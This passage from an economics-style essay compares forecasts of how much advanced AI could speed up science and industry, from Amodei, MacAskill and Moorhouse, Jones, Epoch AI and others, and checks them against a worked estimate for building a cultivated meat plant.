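The best-known forecast comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects "powerful AI" to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Each copy can also order materials, direct people and operate existing laboratory equipment.

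Fitting 50 years of progress into 5, or 100 into 10, is a tenfold speedup. Fitting 50 into 10 is a fivefold speedup, and fitting 100 into 5 is a twentyfold one. The steps that AI doesn't speed up can therefore take at most 20% of the original time for the fivefold speedup, and at most 5% for the twentyfold one.

Amodei asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and doesn't assume that research speeds up in proportion to thinking. A laboratory waiting for cells gains little from more ideas, just as an air force without planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five limiting factors: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the unpredictability of some systems, constraints from humans (such as laws and habits), and the laws of physics. The list covers the physical and regulatory bottlenecks but leaves out money, which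 Believer Meats ran out of.

His tenfold figure rests on a few large discoveries. He estimates that biology makes about one discovery a year as important as CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, and that such discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks talent limits them more than laboratory time does, because the same few people often make several of them and many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. This is good evidence that some delays are cognitive, although researchers spent part of that time on experiments to find out what CRISPR does in bacteria. Examples like this are also a selective sample, because nobody keeps track of the ideas that came as early as they could have.

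Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10. Both are speedups of at least 100, so the implied share is 1% or less in each case and can't explain why he finds one more plausible. The explanation is that he treats waiting as a roughly constant delay, because laboratories can pursue many independent discoveries at once. Suppose the delay is four years and everything else goes 200 times as fast:

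100 years of progress: 4 + 100/200 = 4.5 years, a speedup of 22

1,000 years of progress: 4 + 1,000/200 = 9 years, a speedup of 111

The weakest assumption is that the delay is constant. A thousand years of progress probably contains longer chains of discoveries that depend on each other than a hundred years does, and each discovery in a chain adds its own delay.

The length of the delay depends on how fast people test drugs. Amodei assumes a drug that works very well would take about a year from end to end, and notes that mRNA vaccines for COVID won approval in nine months. Typically, safety tests, human trials and approval take nine years. At that pace, a ten-year window would fit only one generation of drugs, and researchers couldn't use the results to design the next one.

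Amodei names lab-grown meat as a technology that AI could improve but gives no specific date for it. If his range of 5 to 10 years applies, the estimate of 5.7 years for a commercial plant with AI falls within it, while the estimate of 11.1 years for measurable displacement falls slightly outside. But a plant would take only 11.5 years without AI, so building one within that range wouldn't require a tenfold speedup. Only the laboratory process could plausibly go ten times as fast, since its estimated speedup is 4.8 times, with a range extending to 14.

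He is also more optimistic about medicines, which people generally use once they exist, than about technologies that depend on collective political decisions, such as nuclear power. Cultivated meat depends partly on such decisions, because some states have banned it.

Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats his definition of powerful AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls it a sequel and describes Amodei's worry that governments, technology companies and the public vastly underestimate what could go wrong.

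### A century of technology in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a similar claim about technology as a whole. They think AI that can replace human researchers would probably drive a century of progress in less than a decade, so again at most 10% of the original time could go to work that AI doesn't speed up. Their calculation starts from the amount of thinking in the world.

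"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" measures AI research effort by the number of human researchers it would take to do the same work. It estimates that this effort was growing at least 25-fold a year in early 2025, because models at a given level of performance became 10 times more efficient to run each year and the computing power for running them grew 2.5-fold. Human research effort was growing by about 4% a year. The paper also allows for diminishing returns, because easy discoveries run out and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. With both effects included, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade.

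In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it catches up with human effort, or about ten million-fold in ten years. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they round the 600 up to 1,000 and multiply it by ten. The requirement is then 10,000, still only a thousandth of the projected growth. (Their conclusion gives ten billion for a conservative projection, but their table and the fivefold yearly growth both give ten million.)

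The main question is whether a multiplier is the right way to represent physical work. Using one implies that enough thinking can make up for slow experiments. In the two-input weak-link formula with equal weights and physical work held fixed, 10,000 times as much thinking gives 100 times as much progress if the elasticity of substitution is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, it gives only about twice as much progress, and ten million times as much thinking gives almost the same result.

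MacAskill and Moorhouse have reasons to expect thinking to replace many experiments. AI could reanalyse old data, run simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful experiments. The cultivated meat estimate already allows for fewer rounds and attempts, but a new cell line still has to grow for 57 days before anyone can judge it.

Their other answer is that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field doesn't hold it back. If a tenth of all research went 100 times as fast and the rest didn't speed up at all, the average speedup would be

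0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9

A century of progress in a decade could therefore happen even if nine tenths of research didn't accelerate, and a twofold speedup for cultivated meat doesn't contradict the forecast. The forecast explicitly predicts less acceleration in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

But this average is a poor guide to what such a decade would look like. The paper illustrates the decade by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years, so that the Manhattan Project takes three months and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Both required enormous construction projects, which a hundredfold speedup in mathematics wouldn't complete.

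More recent evidence supports their assumptions about the cost of thinking. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, slightly faster than the 10-fold they assumed.

### Factories that build factories

Another response to physical limits is to use AI to remove them. Davidson and Hadshar's *The industrial explosion* (2025) describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories using current physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. Finally, very small machines build almost any structure that physics allows.

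The implied-share calculation doesn't apply to the tenfold rise in output, because an economy can produce ten times as much by running ten times as many factories, each as slow as before. The time this rise takes depends on how quickly output doubles. At one doubling a year, a tenfold increase takes 3.3 years.

Estimates of that doubling time vary widely. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses standard data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Forethought's interview with Binder, explains that the calculation treats labour as free and gives roughly the same result even with heavy regulation. In the January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week and the limits that natural resources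 might impose.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* uses data on wartime mobilisation and similar shocks, which made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast in the most comparable cases. The same boost would double the output of four-legged robots every 5 to 8 months and of more mature types every 10 to 16 months. These figures imply that output now doubles about every 11 months for four-legged robots and every 22 months for the more mature types.

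The evidence therefore gives some support to a yearly doubling of robots, but less to a yearly doubling of a whole economy. A robot factory can buy steel, chips and electricity from suppliers that grow more slowly, but in a self-copying economy the mines and power plants have to double too. Binder also starts counting only once machines can do all the work, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person.

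Even if robots could build the first cultivated meat plant instantly and nothing else changed, the plant would still take 3.7 years to open with AI, down from 5.7, for an overall speedup of 3.1. If approval also took no time, it would open after 2.0 years, for a speedup of 5.8. Those two years would be spent on cell lines, media, pilot batches and trial runs.

Some of the gain doesn't require robots. Epoch AI reports that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries. Building the plant in 11 months would cut the time to 4.7 years with AI and 9.9 years without it. A sterile plant may well take longer than an ordinary factory.

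Robots would matter far more for displacing conventional meat and seafood. Supplying all of the 531 million tonnes that McKinsey projected for 2030 would take about 78,000 plants of the size Humbird modelled. Starting from one plant, the number of plants would have to double about 16 times, which would take about 16 years if it doubled every year or 16 weeks if it doubled every week. The cells could double 16 times in 16 days, so at this stage building the tanks would take longer than growing the cells. Displacement would also depend on whether people wanted to eat cultivated meat.

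### Economists on weak links and research jobs

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and co-author of the weak-link work with Aghion and with Tonetti, accepts that AI may transform the economy but expects this to take decades. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) argues that growth can accelerate greatly only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. In his February 2026 slides of the same title, Jones concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly".

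Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes one of Jones's illustrative calculations. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs, total output would rise by 19%. By the implied-share calculation, producing a given output would still take 84% as long. The weak-link formula gives the same 19% with an elasticity of 0.2 and no movement of resources between tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would double. The 19% estimate is therefore as sensitive to one uncertain number as the optimists' projections are.

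Jones also points out that American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year over the past 150 years, even as electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers arrived. This history is a strong reason to doubt that any one technology will raise growth quickly. It is a weaker reason to doubt it of a technology that could eventually do every task, including research, since none of the earlier ones could.

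Jones and Tonetti's preliminary simulations cover both possibilities. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) quotes the paper as suggesting that output would be 4% higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because he expects earlier automation.

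Their historical analysis gives some support to the robot forecasts. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, productivity (output for given amounts of labour and capital) would have grown 87% less by 2023, even with all the improvements in existing machines. If AI follows this pattern, machines that take over building and laboratory work would raise productivity more than making AI smarter at the research it already does.

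A related criticism comes from Erdil and Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They take issue with Amodei and others who expect AI to affect the economy mainly through research. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a forum post that summarises and criticises the essay, gives their estimate that research and development has contributed only about 20% of the growth in labour productivity. If that share grew ten times as fast and nothing else changed, productivity growth would rise by a factor of

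0.8 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8

Tenfold science would then mean less than threefold growth, so Amodei could be right about biology and Erdil and Barnett right about the economy.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that most of a researcher's tasks aren't reasoning tasks, so AI that can fully replace researchers will be able to do most other jobs. This factual claim has held up less well. By August 2026, Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to company figures that Patel cites in an essay discussed below. This is only partial automation, in a field whose experiments run on computers, so Erdil and Barnett may still be right about laboratory science.

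The cultivated meat estimate supports the emphasis on broad automation. In the timeline with AI, making research instant would save less than a year, while halving the length of every other stage would save 2.4 years.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products and from their spread through society. They expect this spread to take decades, because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners who switched to electricity, for example, gained little until they had redesigned their factories around it.

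In the cultivated meat estimate, AI saves little time between the first plant and measurable displacement. This fits their view but doesn't test it, since most of that delay was an assumption. The data on software releases are better evidence for that view.

### When the clock starts

All these speedups begin when AI becomes good enough, and forecasters disagree about when that will be. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026) that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away.

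Patel's main evidence is how fast AI has advanced in mathematics. He concedes that current systems show little ability to ask important new questions. But he argues that AI research needs this ability less than mathematics does, because developers mostly want methods that work, and AI can find them by persistently trying many combinations of known ideas. In a follow-up podcast, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work.

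His forecast ends at a level of AI skill, so it has no implied share for biology or industry. The argument from persistence also applies poorly to cell culture. With enough chips, a program can quickly try a thousand small changes to an algorithm one after another, but a thousand eight-day tests of culture medium in sequence would take 22 years.

Two weeks later, Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) brought together Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at 10% to 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself for long with a fixed supply of chips and data, which is the weak-link question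 applied to computing power instead of cells.

Erdil doubts the timing more than the physical growth. In an earlier interview, Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu rejected an intelligence explosion but expected the economy eventually to double every year or two, which is close to Binder's figure. Erdil expects AI in 2027 to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

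The arrival date can matter as much as the speedup. Suppose a company started the cultivated meat project in December 2026 and every stage matched the central estimate.

| Vastly better reasoning arrives | Plant opens | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 2032 | 2.0 |
| At the start of 2030 | Early 2035 | 1.4 |
| In 2040 | Mid-2038, without its help | 1.0 |

In the middle row, the company has already done two thirds of the research the slow way. A company that waited until 2030 to start would finish in late 2035, several months after one that started in 2026.

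### Disagreements about finish lines and about facts

The tenfold forecasts and the cautious ones look less contradictory with their finish lines side by side.

| Forecast | Speedup | Finish line | Assumption about physical work | Most that can stay untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 5 to 20 | A century of biology and medicine | Many projects run at once, and good drugs take about a year to test | 5% to 20% |
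| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 10 or more | Average progress across technology | Ten times as much thinking makes up for it | 10% |
| Davidson and Hadshar, first stage | Tenfold output | Physical production | People build and operate under AI direction | Not applicable |
| Jones, illustrative case | 1.19 | Output of the whole economy | Half of all inputs stay as they are | 84% |
| Cultivated meat, central estimate | 2.0 | One commercial plant | Builders and regulators mostly work as before | 50% |

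Some of these disagreements would disappear if both sides named the same finish line. Others concern facts, and future evidence could settle them.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Would tenfold science mean tenfold economic growth? | Finish line | Stating which of the two the forecast covers |
| Can technology advance tenfold while some fields barely move? | Mostly finish line | Saying how the average weights each field |
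| How much can thinking replace experiments? | Fact | Counts of the rounds that similar projects need with and without AI |
| How fast can robots multiply? | Fact | The time a robot factory takes to make the equipment for another, including its materials |
| Will institutions speed up? | Fact | Dated records of reviews, with the waiting time shown separately |
| When will AI match the best experts? | Fact | Results on long research tasks, not only on problems with quick checks |

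The question about experiments probably matters most for laboratory science, while the one about robots probably matters most for industry. Institutions may be the hardest to forecast, because faster technology could lead governments either to simplify their rules or to add new ones.

### A procedure for another field

The same steps work for other fields, although the answers may look very different.

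1. Choose a finish line. Name the product or result, the price if it has one, the place, and the event that counts as success. Check whether the forecast covers one project or an average over many.
2. Find a cost model, or sketch one, and list the conditions it depends on. In a field that sells nothing, such as particle physics, use the budget and schedule of a completed project.
3. Sort the conditions by asking what a perfect plan would remove, shrink or leave alone. If the forecast also assumes robots or new laws, keep their effects separate.
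4. Collect durations from real projects, including failed ones. Use calendar time instead of working hours, and mark every guess.
5. Find the critical path, shorten the thinking on it, and look for the longest chain again. Ask also whether better planning would reduce the number of rounds.
6. Calculate a slow and a fast case, and give both the speedup and the years saved. Then divide the original time by the speedup in the published forecast, and check whether the steps that AI leaves untouched fit into what remains.

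The last check can be quick. A drug typically takes 13.5 years to develop, so a tenfold speedup would allow 16 months, but Phase III trials alone usually take 30 months. Unless trials change, the forecast can't come true for the time a typical drug takes. It can still come true for exceptional drugs, or for the number of drugs discovered each year.

Several features of cultivated meat don't carry over to other fields. The meat is made of living cells, so engineers can't swap them for something faster, whereas a battery researcher who finds one material too slow to make can switch to another. Cultivated meat also has to compete with a cheap commodity. A new cancer drug can sell at a high price from the start, so the cost of the first factory matters much less.

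Money is also unusually scarce in cultivated meat. If AI produces a promising result in another field, investors may rush to fund that field, and its companies could more easily afford to build during the approval process.

The estimate also follows one product through a single chain of steps. A field that needs many separate discoveries, as Amodei says biology does, can gain more from running projects in parallel. In fields where researchers don't yet know what is blocking them, one good idea could save decades, or a year of experiments could reveal another obstacle. Nobody can list the conditions in advance, so a cost model would give a false sense of precision.
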